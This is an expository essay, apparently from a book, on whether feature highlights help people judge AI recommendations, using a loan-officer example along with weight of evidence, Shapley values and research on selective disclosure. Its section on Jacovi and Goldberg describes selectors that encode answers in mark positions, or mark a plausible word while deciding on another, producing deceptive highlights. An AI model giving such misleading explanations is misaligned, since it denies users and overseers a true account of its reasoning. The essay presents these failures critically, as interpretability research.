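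An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal needs to know whether the highlight over her letter is a summary or supporting evidence. If it is a summary, she can complain that the model did not use the unmarked sentence about her new job, but if it is supporting evidence, the model may have used that sentence.

One kind of system tries to make the summary reading true by design. A neural network called the selector processes the whole text and marks some of the words. A second network, the predictor, receives only the marked words and predicts the answer. Researchers had accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector processes the whole text, so it can determine the answer before it marks any words. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways this can go wrong.

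The selector can encode the answer in the pattern of marks. It could mark words near the beginning of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative", and the predictor could learn to use the position and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a single mark can be enough to encode the answer if the input fully determines the right answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers. With four news topics, a mark on the first word could stand for world news, a mark on the second for sport, and so on.

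To see whether real systems leave such traces, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a system's answer from the positions of the marks alone, without the words. For film reviews, which had two possible answers, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. For news articles with four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time across three systems, against 25% for random guessing. They note that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern. The results may also have innocent explanations. Articles on different topics may have their telling words in different places, and random guessing is easy to beat if a system gives some answers more often than others. Still, the positions carried information about the answer that few readers would think to look for.

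In the other failure, the selector bases its decision on one passage but passes a different one to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review whose writer enjoyed learning about the history of Iran but was disappointed that the film was so short. Suppose "Iran" predicts a negative review more strongly than "disappointed" does, since "disappointed" also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". The selector has learned from words marked by human annotators, who avoid citing a country as grounds for a bad review. It therefore reaches "negative" because of "Iran" but marks "disappointed". The predictor receives only that word and also outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the answer, but readers couldn't tell this from the highlight, which looks convincing and counts as faithful by the usual standard.

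Restricting the predictor to a few words also tends to make it less accurate. On the news articles, the three systems made 33%, 50% and 199% more errors than similar models that read the full text, although the underlying networks varied between comparisons.

### Predict-select-verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of events, which they call predict-select-verify. The model first answers from the full text. A selector then marks some words, and the model runs again with everything else hidden. The highlight is acceptable only if the answer stays the same:

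$$m(h \odot x) = m(x)$$

Here *m* is the model, *x* is the full text, *h* is the pattern of marks, and *h* ⊙ *x* is the text with the unmarked words hidden.

The model answers before the selector marks any words, so the selector cannot influence the answer and highlighting does not reduce accuracy. The check also guarantees that the marked words are enough for the model to give this answer, so the evidence reading is correct. The summary reading may still be wrong, because the model may also have used many unmarked words.

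In the loan file, more than one highlight passes this check. Given only the stable job, the model estimates the risk at 11% and answers "will repay", so a highlight on the job passes. Given only the late payment, it estimates the risk at exactly 50%, which favours neither answer. A verified highlight could mark the job alone, as the designer in the earlier example did, and omit the entry with the largest Shapley score. It would correctly show that the job is enough to produce the answer, but it would badly mislead an officer who took it for a summary. An empty highlight also passes, because with no entries the model uses the 20% default rate and still answers "will repay".

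Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights can pass and that some are trivial, such as the single word "nice" in a long and mixed product review. They therefore ask for a contrast, meaning the smallest addition that moves the model from some other answer to the one it gave. In one example, BERT, a language model they had trained to sort news, classified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, it classified the story correctly. Adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error.

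That would help a developer find the fault, but it also shows why verification is weak evidence of whether a recommendation is right. One part of the story was sufficient for "business" and another for "science and technology", so the procedure would have accepted a highlight for whichever answer the model gave. LIME and SHAP highlights don't undergo even this check. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that if software marks the words with the highest scores, a reader may take them as supporting the answer but not as sufficient for it.

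### Measuring the weight of evidence

Suppose that the officer now asks about the applicant instead of the model. How far should each entry in the file move her? The statistician I. J. Good popularised a measure for this from 1950 onwards, and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used it to build explanations of machine-learning models. The weight of evidence that an observation *e* provides for a hypothesis *h* is the change it makes to the log-odds of *h*. By Bayes' rule, this equals the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is if *h* is true than if it is false:

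$$W(h:e) = \log\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\bar h \mid e)} - \log\frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)} = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \bar h)}$$

The symbol *h̄* means that *h* is false. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, a fever has a weight of log 2, or 0.69, in favour of flu. The weight is the same whether flu is common or rare. To get a probability, a doctor has to add the weight to the log-odds she started with.

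Good proved that weight of evidence is the only measure, apart from the choice of units, that meets three requirements. It depends only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, it is enough to calculate the new probability from the starting one, and the weights of separate pieces of evidence can be added together. If the pieces are related, the weight of each has to take account of those already counted, as *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out.

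In the loan file, the weights in favour of default come from how common the late payment and the stable job are among defaulters and among those who repay:

$$\log\frac{0.40}{0.10} = +1.39 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{0.40}{0.80} = -0.69$$

The officer starts from the 20% default rate, which is a log-odds of −1.39. The late payment adds 1.39, raising the applicant's risk to 50%. The stable job then lowers the log-odds to −0.69, a risk of 33%, which is the same as the model's estimate.

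### From weights to Shapley values

The Shapley scores for the same two entries, +1.51 and −0.50, differ from these weights because they compare the applicant with the average one. In log-odds, the model's output is the starting value plus one weight for each entry. When the calculation leaves an entry out, it fills the gap with the average weight of that entry over all applicants. Putting the entry back replaces the average with the applicant's own weight. The change is the same whichever other entries are present, so averaging over the possible orders makes no difference:

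$$\phi_i = W_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\,[W_i(X_i)]$$

The expectation on the right is the average over applicants. A clean payment record has a weight of log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. Since 16% of applicants have a late payment, the average weight of the payment record is 0.16 × 1.39 − 0.84 × 0.41, or −0.12. Lacking a stable job has a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or +1.10. Since 72% of applicants have stable jobs, the average weight of the job entry is −0.19.

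| Entry | Weight of evidence | Average weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | +1.39 | −0.12 | +1.51 |
| Stable job | −0.69 | −0.19 | −0.50 |

The averages do not vanish from the sum. They move into the baseline, which is −1.39 − 0.12 − 0.19, or −1.70.

Because of this comparison, a Shapley value depends on the other applicants. If half of all applicants defaulted and the entries were as informative as before, both weights would stay the same, but the late payment's score would fall from +1.51 to +1.34 and the job's would go from −0.50 to −0.72.

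When a feature has more than two values, the weight of a value and its Shapley value can have opposite signs. Suppose the file also records income. Among defaulters, 45% have a low income, 45% a middle one and 10% a high one. Among those who repay, the figures are 10%, 50% and 40%. A middle income is slightly more common among people who repay, so its weight is −0.11, which is mild evidence of repayment. The average weight across applicants is −0.27, which is stronger evidence of repayment. The Shapley value of a middle income is therefore +0.16, and the officer sees a short red bar beside an entry that should reassure her a little. The bar correctly shows that this income makes the applicant look riskier than average, but it isn't evidence of default.

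This relation holds when the entries are independent of each other, both among defaulters and among those who repay. In a model where one entry changes the meaning of another, no entry has a single weight. Even for logistic regression, which adds up its inputs, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had to make assumptions to split the total weight between features.

These weights describe real applicants only because the imaginary model has learned the frequencies exactly. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that probabilities from a learned model may not match the true ones, and that their ratio then needs calibration before anyone can treat it as a weight of evidence. Suppose fewer defaulters now have a late payment, so that late payments are only twice as common among defaulters as among other applicants. Their true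 weight is then 0.69, and this applicant's risk is 20%. If nobody retrains the model, the red bar stays the same length. It still accurately shows what the model computed, but it overstates the evidence about the applicant.

### A large weight for the wrong hypothesis

A weight of evidence is always for or against a particular hypothesis, and even a very large one may concern something the officer never asked about. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, apply the measure to claims of the form "these features are relevant". They run a method with random variation, such as LIME, many times on one case and record which features rank highest each time. They treat the share of runs that select a given set as the probability that the set is relevant. Before any runs, they give a set of *k* features a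 probability of 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>.

For a set of two features, the starting probability is 25%. If 19 out of 20 runs select exactly that set, the probability rises to 95% and the weight is 4.0, almost three times that of the late payment. If all 20 runs select it, the weight is infinite. Conti and colleagues prove that when the set comes from the method's own average scores, the weight grows without limit as the scores vary less from run to run. Their proof assumes that the scores are independent and always sum to 1, which is impossible if the scores vary, but the result is easy to see without the proof because runs with more similar scores select the same features more often.

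For this reason, Conti and colleagues treat the weight as a measure of the method's stability. A program that marked the first two words of every letter would also score infinity. Stability matters because a highlight that changes on each run is hard to trust. But a stable highlight doesn't show that the model used the marked words, let alone that the applicant will default.

### Counting the same evidence twice

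An officer who has read the file properly has already counted the late payment. Her estimate is 33%. The software then shows her the recommendation with a long red bar, and the late payment strikes her afresh. If she treats it as something new, she adds its weight again:

$$-0.69 + 1.39 = +0.69$$

This is a 67% risk of default. She now expects default instead of repayment, although she has learned nothing about the applicant. If she used the bar's length, +1.51, as the weight, she would arrive at 69%.

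The same bar can also correct a mistake. An officer who overlooked the late payment and considered only the stable job would put the risk at 11%. If the bar draws her attention to the late payment and she adds its full weight, she reaches 33%, which is the right answer in every case. The table shows the result in each case, and also for an officer who noticed the late payment but gave it only half its weight.

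| Officer's earlier use of the late payment | Estimate before the highlight | Estimate after adding +1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked it | 11% | 33% |
| Gave it half its weight | 20% | 50% |
| Gave it full weight | 33% | 67% |

The same highlight shifts all three officers' estimates by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but only the officer who overlooked the entry should shift that much. An experimenter who recorded only the size of the shift could not tell warranted persuasion from double counting. The final estimate is not enough to identify the error either, because an officer who added the two weights and forgot that only 20% of applicants default would also arrive at 67%.

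Forgetting the starting rate is a realistic mistake. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave ten machine-learning practitioners a roughly 40-minute tutorial on weights of evidence, and seven of them struggled with the probabilities that apply before any evidence. Most ignored these probabilities or used them incorrectly, though they could still answer questions that depended on them when the tool displayed them.

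The recommendation can also lead to double counting. The same two entries raised the AI's estimate from 20% to 33%, a weight of +0.69. If an officer who is already at 33% treats the AI's estimate as an independent second opinion, she counts that weight again and reaches 50%.

### What an explanation adds for an ideal reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, generalise the point about new information. They compare displays by how well an ideal reasoner could do with them. This reasoner knows exactly how often each combination of features, predictions and explanations goes with each outcome, calculates without error, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If she sees *V*, her average performance is

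$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\,[u(a, s) \mid V = v]\Bigr]$$

Here *s* is the true state (such as whether the applicant will default), *a* is an action (such as lending or refusing), and *u* is the payoff of that action in that state. No real person who sees the same display can do better on average.

Their Proposition 1 concerns an explanation *Z* that a program computes from the features *X* and the model's prediction *Ŷ*. For the ideal reasoner, who already has both, the explanation adds nothing:

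$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}$$

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing the true state, then A is at least as useful as B for any decision, because a person who has A could always produce B and act on that. Guo and colleagues apply this in both directions. A person with the features and the prediction can run the attribution method to get the highlight, and a person with all three can ignore the highlight. Each set of information is therefore at least as useful as the other, so they are equally useful.

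In the loan example, every applicant with a late payment and a stable job gets the same two bars, and one in three of these applicants defaults. Adding the bars to the file doesn't identify a riskier or safer group among them. The proof assumes that an explanation is fully determined by its inputs, whereas LIME also uses random sampling. This doesn't make the bars more informative, because the random numbers are unrelated to whether the applicant repays.

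A corollary is that the model's prediction also adds nothing if the ideal reasoner has every feature the model used.

Highlights may still be useful, because nobody knows the exact frequency of disease for every possible pattern of pixels in an X-ray. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects a highlight to help must be assuming that the decision-maker falls short of the ideal reasoner in some way. The designer then has to say how the decision-maker falls short and why a highlight would make up for it.

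### When a highlight can still help

Limited attention is the simplest case. The officer who overlooked the late payment had it on her screen but did not use it. Guo and colleagues describe such people as working from a blurred version of the features. A highlight helps them if it takes less effort to use than the features do. They argue that designers implicitly assume this whenever they display a highlight. Whether it is true of a particular display has to be tested by experiment.

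People may also see a feature without knowing what it indicates. Chen and colleagues discuss software that detects fake hotel reviews and highlights the word "Chicago". In the dataset, paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who make up a visit are less likely to mention specific details such as a street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out learns something true about fake reviews, at least in that dataset, that the ideal reasoner would already have known.

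In other cases, the model has features that the person cannot see. If the officer's screen shows only the stable job, she learns from the red bar that there was a late payment, and her estimate should rise from 11% to 33%. Proposition 1 does not apply here, because she doesn't have the features from which the program computed the highlight. Printing the late payment on her screen would inform her just as well.

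The person may also know something that the model does not. For example, the model estimates a risk of 75% for an applicant with a late payment and no stable job, and recommends refusal. The officer knows that the payment was late because of an error at the bank. A highlight on the late payment shows her that the recommendation depends on this mistake. With a clean record the risk would be 33%, so she has good reason to lend. She could not have worked this out from the highlight alone. An ideal reasoner with her knowledge would have reached 33% without the highlight, but a real officer might not have realised how much the model relied on the late payment.

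Chen and colleagues prove a related result about people who have no knowledge of the task. Once such a person has seen the model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model cannot improve her judgement of the case or of the model's errors, and her best policy is to follow the model. It follows that complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone, is impossible in tasks that people have not mastered unless they bring relevant intuitions. Together with Proposition 1, this means that highlights cannot help the alien, who knows nothing about the task, or the ideal reasoner, who knows everything about it, so they can benefit only people whose knowledge is somewhere in between.

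The argument about the alien has one exception. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the model's answer is the best it can provide, but a yes-or-no answer hides how confident the model is. The model answers "will repay" both for this applicant, whose risk is 33%, and for one with a clean record and a stable job, whose risk is 8%. If the display includes the baseline, a reader can tell the two apart by adding up the bars. If the model has learned the true frequencies, its recommendation is much more likely to be wrong for the riskier applicant. A printed probability would give the reader the same information with less work.

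Guo and colleagues also argue that an explanation can improve decisions without letting the person check the recommendation, contrary to Fok and Weld's influential argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. Their example is a statement of the model's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case and so can't verify any single recommendation, but can still help people decide when to trust their own knowledge instead.

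### Plausibility and the weight of a sensible-looking highlight

People who cannot work out the answer for themselves may judge a recommendation by its highlight. Guo and colleagues suggest that, as a rule of thumb, they might rely on the AI more when the highlighted features match those they would have used themselves. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with staged AI predictions, where participants agreed with the AI more often if the explanation fitted their intuitions.

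Whether the rule is good depends on how often wrong recommendations also come with sensible-looking highlights. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of cases, and its highlights look sensible for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A sensible highlight then has a weight of log(0.9/0.8), or +0.12, in favour of the recommendation, and the officer's confidence should rise from 70% to 72%. An odd highlight has a weight of log(0.1/0.2), or −0.69, and her confidence should fall from 70% to 54%. In this example, an odd highlight is much more informative than a sensible one.

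If a designer adjusts the highlights until almost all of them look sensible, they no longer help people tell whether the AI is right. When 99% look sensible whether or not the AI is right, a sensible highlight has zero weight as evidence that it is right. People who still find it reassuring will rely on wrong recommendations more than they should.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal for a different reason. People explain things to teach, learn, check each other's understanding, assign blame, or justify themselves and persuade. The person explaining may want to persuade, but the listener often does not share that goal. Someone who consults an AI wants to understand how it reached its answer and has not asked to be convinced, even when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, a convincing explanation makes the error resemble a deliberate lie instead of an innocent mistake.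 Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want software to make the model's steps clear and let the user decide whether they are plausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that making highlights more plausible does not solve the problem with Trojan explanations, which is that readers misunderstand how the system works. Marks that encode the answer by their position tend to look strange, so requiring plausibility might exclude them, but the misunderstanding would remain. Their film review example supports this, because the selector marked "disappointed" instead of "Iran" after learning to imitate human annotators, so training for plausibility produced the deceptive highlight.

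The finding that highlights help only people with relevant knowledge is a good reason to mark features the reader can understand, such as words or entries in a file. It does not justify choosing plausible highlights, which mark the features she expects, because comparing a highlight with her own knowledge can alert her to an error only if the highlight can differ from what she expects.

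## How the choice of what to highlight persuades

A loan file can run to dozens of pages, and an officer with a queue of applicants may read only what the software highlights. The highlights then determine what she knows about the applicant. Even if every highlighted entry is true, she can misjudge the applicant because of what the software left unmarked.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and marks at most *k* of them. The decision-maker sees only the marked features and their values, infers the rest as best she can, and chooses an action. The algorithm makes no recommendation, and in the main model its designer wants the same outcome as she does.

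### Naive and sophisticated readers

Guo and Spiess compare two ways of reading the same marks. A naive reader updates on the marked values and ignores the fact that something selected them. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and also asks why it picked these features. If *x* is the full case, σ the rule, *I* the set of marked features and *x<sub>I</sub>* their values, the two readers believe

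$$P_{\text{naive}} = P(\,\cdot \mid x_I) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{soph}} = P(\,\cdot \mid x_I,\ \sigma(x) = I)$$

Suppose the lender's software marks the one feature that most raises the risk, or nothing if none does. A late payment has a weight of evidence of +1.39 and an unstable job +1.10, so the software marks the late payment whenever there is one. It marks an unstable job only if the payment record is clean.

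| What the software marks | Share of applicants | Naive estimate of default | Sophisticated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 16.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Unstable job | 21.6% | 43% | 33% |
| Nothing | 62.4% | 20% | 7.7% |

When the software marks an unstable job, the sophisticated officer infers that there was no late payment, since the software would have marked that instead. When it marks nothing, she infers a clean record and a stable job. The naive officer infers nothing from an unmarked file, so she keeps her estimate at the 20% default rate.

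The sophisticated officer's estimates average 20% over all applicants, as they should. The naive officer's average almost 30%, because the rule shows her only bad news and she never treats the lack of it as good news. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 40%, the naive officer rejects every applicant with a clean record and an unstable job, although two-thirds of them would repay.

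An officer who takes into account how the software chooses what to highlight can infer only what that choice reveals. When an applicant has a late payment and a stable job, the software highlights the late payment, and both officers put the risk at 50%, although the full file would justify 33%. The software would have highlighted the late payment whatever the applicant's job, so the highlight carries no information about the job.

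### Rules built for one kind of reader

If all the officers were sophisticated, the designer could convey both entries with a single mark. The software would mark the payment record when the entries agree (both good or both bad) and the job when they conflict. An officer who knew this rule could work out the unmarked entry. For the applicant with a late payment and a stable job, the software would mark the job. A sophisticated officer would deduce the late payment and estimate 33%, while a naive officer would see only a stable job and estimate 11%. The rule is a Trojan explanation of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg described, except that here the designer means well.

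Guo and Spiess show that the damage from such a code has no upper limit. In their example, one feature is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or some odd number *B*, and all four combinations are equally likely. The reader guesses both values, and her loss is the squared error. A coded rule gives the sophisticated reader a loss of zero. The naive reader's average loss is (*B*² + 1)/8, compared with 1/4 if the algorithm always marked the feature with the larger range. With *B* = 9, that is 10.25 instead of 0.25.

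The opposite mismatch can also do harm, because a rule that is best for naive readers may deprive sophisticated ones of a code from which they could have learned everything. But a sophisticated reader with accurate beliefs never does worse on average than a naive one under the same rule. Guo and Spiess therefore favour designing for naive readers when the designer doesn't know which kind to expect, since this limits the worst case.

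Highlights are also easier to compute for naive readers than for sophisticated ones. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem in reasonable time as the problem grows. This holds even if each feature has two values and the algorithm may mark only one feature. The problem is hard because a sophisticated reader responds to the whole group of cases that share a highlight, so marking the job in one file changes what a marked job means in all the others. For a naive reader, the program can treat each file separately and try every set of up to *k* features. With 43 features, there are 13,288 sets of three or fewer but over 1.9 billion sets of exactly ten, so for larger *k* Guo and Spiess use a greedy method that adds the most helpful feature at each step.

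They find the exact best rule for naive readers in one simple case. If the features are independent, each is true or false, and the aim is to convey the whole case, the algorithm should mark the most surprising values. Suppose a case has a great many features, each true 20% of the time, and the algorithm may mark a tenth of them. The average squared error per feature is 0.160 without marks and 0.144 if the algorithm marks the same tenth in every case. If it marks true features instead, the error falls to 0.096 for a naive reader and 0.080 for a sophisticated one, who infers that the features the algorithm passed over are false.

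When features are related, highlighting one more of them can mislead a naive reader. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have condition A, condition B or neither, and in fact has neither. A doctor who knows nothing else gives each condition a probability of one in three. If the software reveals only that A is absent, she raises the probability of B to one in two, and her total squared error across A and B rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

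### Ten features against forty-three

Guo and Spiess tested their rules on survey data for 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Each home had 44 features, including the owner's estimate of its market value. The algorithm had access to this estimate but could not highlight it. The simulated reader was naive and had the averages and correlations of all the features. Half of the loss came from the reader's error about the owner's estimate and half from errors about the other features, and the total was scaled so that showing nothing gave a loss of 1.

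| Features marked | Best fixed list found | Most unusual features of each home | Features chosen greedily for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Highlighting ten features chosen for each home gave a lower loss than highlighting all 43. One version of the greedy rule stopped when highlighting another feature would increase the loss. It highlighted a median of 25 features per home and reached a loss of 0.132. Guo and Spiess explain that features only weakly related to the price add noise to the reader's estimate of it.

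The greedy rule's advantage may come from its use of each home's true price. It chose which features to highlight by checking which ones brought the reader closest to that price. For an expensive home, it could highlight the features that suggest a high price and leave out those that suggest a low one. If the simulation's statistical model were exactly right, no rule without access to the price could do better on average than showing all 43 features. Software that values a home before a sale does not have the price, so it could not use the greedy rule.

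Only one rule in the table adapts to each home without using the price. It marks the home's unusual features, and it did worse than the fixed list at every size below the full 43 features. The rule is crude because it ignores how much each feature matters and how features are related, so a better one might succeed. But the simulation does not show that choosing features case by case helps when the algorithm isn't given the price.

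Sophisticated reading did not help on the real homes either. With one greedily chosen feature, the simulated sophisticated reader had a loss of 0.439, against 0.392 for the naive reader. With three features, the losses were 0.264 and 0.249. On artificial homes generated from the assumed statistical model, the sophisticated reader did better than the naive one, as the theory predicts. Guo and Spiess conclude that the model fitted the real housing market imperfectly. To judge well why a feature was chosen, a reader needs an accurate picture of both the rule and the market.

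Guo and Spiess modelled both readers as formulas and tested no people, and they expect real decision-makers to mix the two ways of reading. Some evidence on how people read selective disclosures comes from economics experiments in which one person chooses what to disclose to another. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of whatever they left out. The receivers did not become more suspicious, which is closer to naive reading. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied senders who try to influence a receiver by selecting verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and confirmed the main qualitative predictions of the theory they tested. The senders in both experiments were people, and receivers might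 be less suspicious of software than of a person with something to gain.

### Missing a feature or reading it differently

When the AI disagrees with a decision-maker who has already examined the case, she has to work out why, and what the software reveals about its reasons affects whether she gives way. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between attention differences, where the AI detected a feature that she missed, and comprehension differences, where both detected the same feature but disagree about what it means. An officer who overlooked the late payment has an attention difference with the model, while one who saw it but thinks late payments matter little has a comprehension difference.

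Their model can be illustrated with a medical diagnosis. A scan may show one, both or neither of two findings. One finding is decisive, meaning it is present exactly when the disease is, and the other is irrelevant, but nobody knows for certain which is which. The doctor and the AI can each miss a finding that is there, but neither ever sees one that isn't. Each also has an opinion about which finding is decisive.

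The table below applies the model to one doctor, using the values from one of Li and colleagues' graphs. About a quarter of patients have the disease. The AI detects 92% of the findings that are present and correctly identifies the decisive one 78% of the time, while the doctor scores 82% on both. She has seen only the finding she considers irrelevant, so she puts the chance of disease at 24% and predicts no disease, while the AI predicts disease.

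| What she then learns | Chance of this, given the disagreement | Her belief that the disease is present |
|---|---|---|
| The AI saw the finding she considers decisive | 15% | 100% |
| The AI did not see it and relies on the other finding | 85% | 46% |
| Only that the AI says yes | – | 54% |

In the first row, she is certain because she now knows both findings are present and one of them must be decisive. In the second row, the AI has only offered a different opinion about which finding matters. She trusts her own judgement on that a little more, so her answer stays no.

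If the software does not show its reasons, she cannot tell which row she is in. She averages over both, and the small chance that she missed something raises her belief above one half. She says yes, even though in 85% of such disagreements the AI's reason would not have convinced her. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect. It is stronger for a doctor who knows that she often overlooks things. If this doctor noticed only 60% of findings, she would see a 27% chance that the AI had detected the one she considers decisive, and her belief would rise to 61%.

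Here, hiding the AI's reasons persuades her more often but makes her decisions worse. When she can see the reasons, she says yes in the first row and no in the second, and is right in 61% of these disagreements, compared with 54% when the reasons are hidden and she always says yes. Hiding the reasons can also make her less accurate when she and the AI agree. The AI may have said no after seeing the finding that she considers decisive and dismissing it as irrelevant. If she knew this, she might change her answer to yes, but a "no" without reasons doesn't prompt her to reconsider.

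Li and colleagues cite two studies of real users that fit their prediction. In one, people followed recommendations about anti-rejection drugs more often when they were not shown the software's explanations of individual cases. In the other, people complied more with an uninterpretable inventory algorithm than with an interpretable one that performed similarly. Neither result establishes that averaging was the cause, since people may also comply more when they see less information they could dispute.

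### What the argument about hidden reasons assumes

The result relies on several assumptions. The doctor is a perfect Bayesian who knows how good she and the AI are at seeing and at judging. Fewer than half of patients have the disease, and irrelevant findings are no more common than the disease. The doctor and the AI are both skilled enough that neither would say yes because of a finding they consider irrelevant.

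The most important assumption is that the doctor can miss things but never imagines them, so a finding that the AI points out proves an oversight. The result still holds if false alarms are rare, but it reverses if people raise false alarms and never miss anything. A doctor who saw nothing then knows that nothing was there and dismisses any finding the AI reports. Attention differences become the less persuasive kind, and hiding the reasons makes the AI less persuasive.

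The doctor's skill matters too. A doctor with excellent judgement may discount a bare recommendation but change her mind when the AI shows her what she missed. The direction of the disagreement also matters. If she has said yes and the AI recommends no, hiding the AI's reasons narrows the range of skill levels at which it can change her mind.

Li and colleagues also find settings in which hiding the reasons improves accuracy, the main one being when decision-makers care about looking competent. Suppose some doctors judge perfectly which finding is decisive, others judge this worse than the AI, and an evaluator watches how each responds to a disagreement. If the reasons are visible, following the AI in a comprehension difference reveals weak judgement, so the weaker doctors copy the stronger ones and refuse. If the reasons are hidden, even the strong doctors sometimes have good reason to follow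 the AI, so the weaker ones can follow it without embarrassment. Hiding the reasons therefore raises average accuracy if enough of the doctors are weak.

This depends on the weaker doctors being able to imitate the stronger ones. If auditors check the decisions or require doctors to document them, a strong doctor can prove her judgement by resisting, and the benefit may disappear. An employer can also tackle the reputational problem by letting doctors consult the AI in private.

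In the other setting that Li and colleagues study, the doctor can gather more evidence at some cost, for example by ordering another test. If she can see what the AI based its answer on, she can judge whether the answer is sensible without checking for herself, and she may rely on the AI. If she sees only the recommendation, she can't tell why the AI disagrees with her, so another test is worth more to her. Hiding the reasons can therefore lead her to gather more evidence, which sometimes makes her final decision more accurate.

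In Li and colleagues' model, an interpretable AI shows both what it detected and which finding was decisive. A heatmap that flags several abnormalities without showing their weights provides only part of this information, and Li and colleagues would still call such an AI uninterpretable. They suggest that organisations may do better with flags than with detailed rationales that challenge a professional's judgement.

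### Accuracy today and learning for later

A comprehension difference need not last, because people can learn what a feature means by using it. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, ask which features an algorithm should show to someone who misjudges some of them but improves with practice. In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent features. Feature *j* has a true weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and the person believes that the weight is *b<sub>j</sub>*. The algorithm shows her some features and hides the rest, and her expected squared error is

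$$\text{error} = \sum_{\text{hidden } j} w_j^2 \;+\; \sum_{\text{shown } j} (b_j - w_j)^2$$

This assumes that she has the right baseline. Hiding a feature adds its full importance to her error, whereas showing it adds only her mistake about that importance. Showing a feature with a positive weight helps if she believes the weight is between zero and twice its true value. If she believes it is higher than that, she overreacts so much that she would be better off not seeing the feature.

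In the paper's example, a doctor can use three tests:

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Change in error from showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.1600 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.0400 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.0075 |

With no tests shown, the decision-maker's error is 0.14. For a single patient, the algorithm should show her tests 2 and 3, which lowers her error to 0.0925. It should leave out test 1, although that test is the most informative, because she relies on it far too heavily. Showing all three tests would raise her error to 0.2525.

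Suppose instead that she sees many patients and learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm always shows all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later patient. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later patient, because she never learns test 1's true weight. By the third patient, her total error is lower with all three tests.

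Whether showing test 1 is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the designer cares about later patients. Let δ be the weight of each patient relative to the one before. With one-step learning, showing the test is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.64. If the doctor's misjudgement instead shrinks by only a tenth each time she uses the test, δ has to be at least 0.90.

Noti and colleagues prove that some fixed set of features, shown from the first case onwards, is always at least as good as any changing sequence. Starting with familiar tests and introducing a hard one later is therefore never better than showing the best fixed set throughout. Delaying a difficult feature postpones the benefit of learning it as well as the drawbacks.

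Their paper contains no experiment, and its main analysis assumes that the designer knows the true weights, the person's mistaken weights and how fast she learns. It also assumes that practice always brings her closer to the truth. The second assumption is doubtful in lending, where a loan officer may wait years for the outcome of a loan and never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

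Noti and colleagues also point out that simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating her are mathematically indistinguishable, since in both cases the algorithm withholds informative features because of how she would react to them. In their model, though, the designer wants her to be accurate.

### When the designer wants something else

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who wants someone else to take a particular action, whatever the truth is. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly.

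A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. This investigation points to guilt in 60% of cases, and in half of those the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

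Bayes' rule limits what the prosecutor can do, because a rational judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. In this example, her belief is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four. A naive reader doesn't have this protection. The officer's estimates, for example, averaged almost 30% in a population where 20% defaulted.

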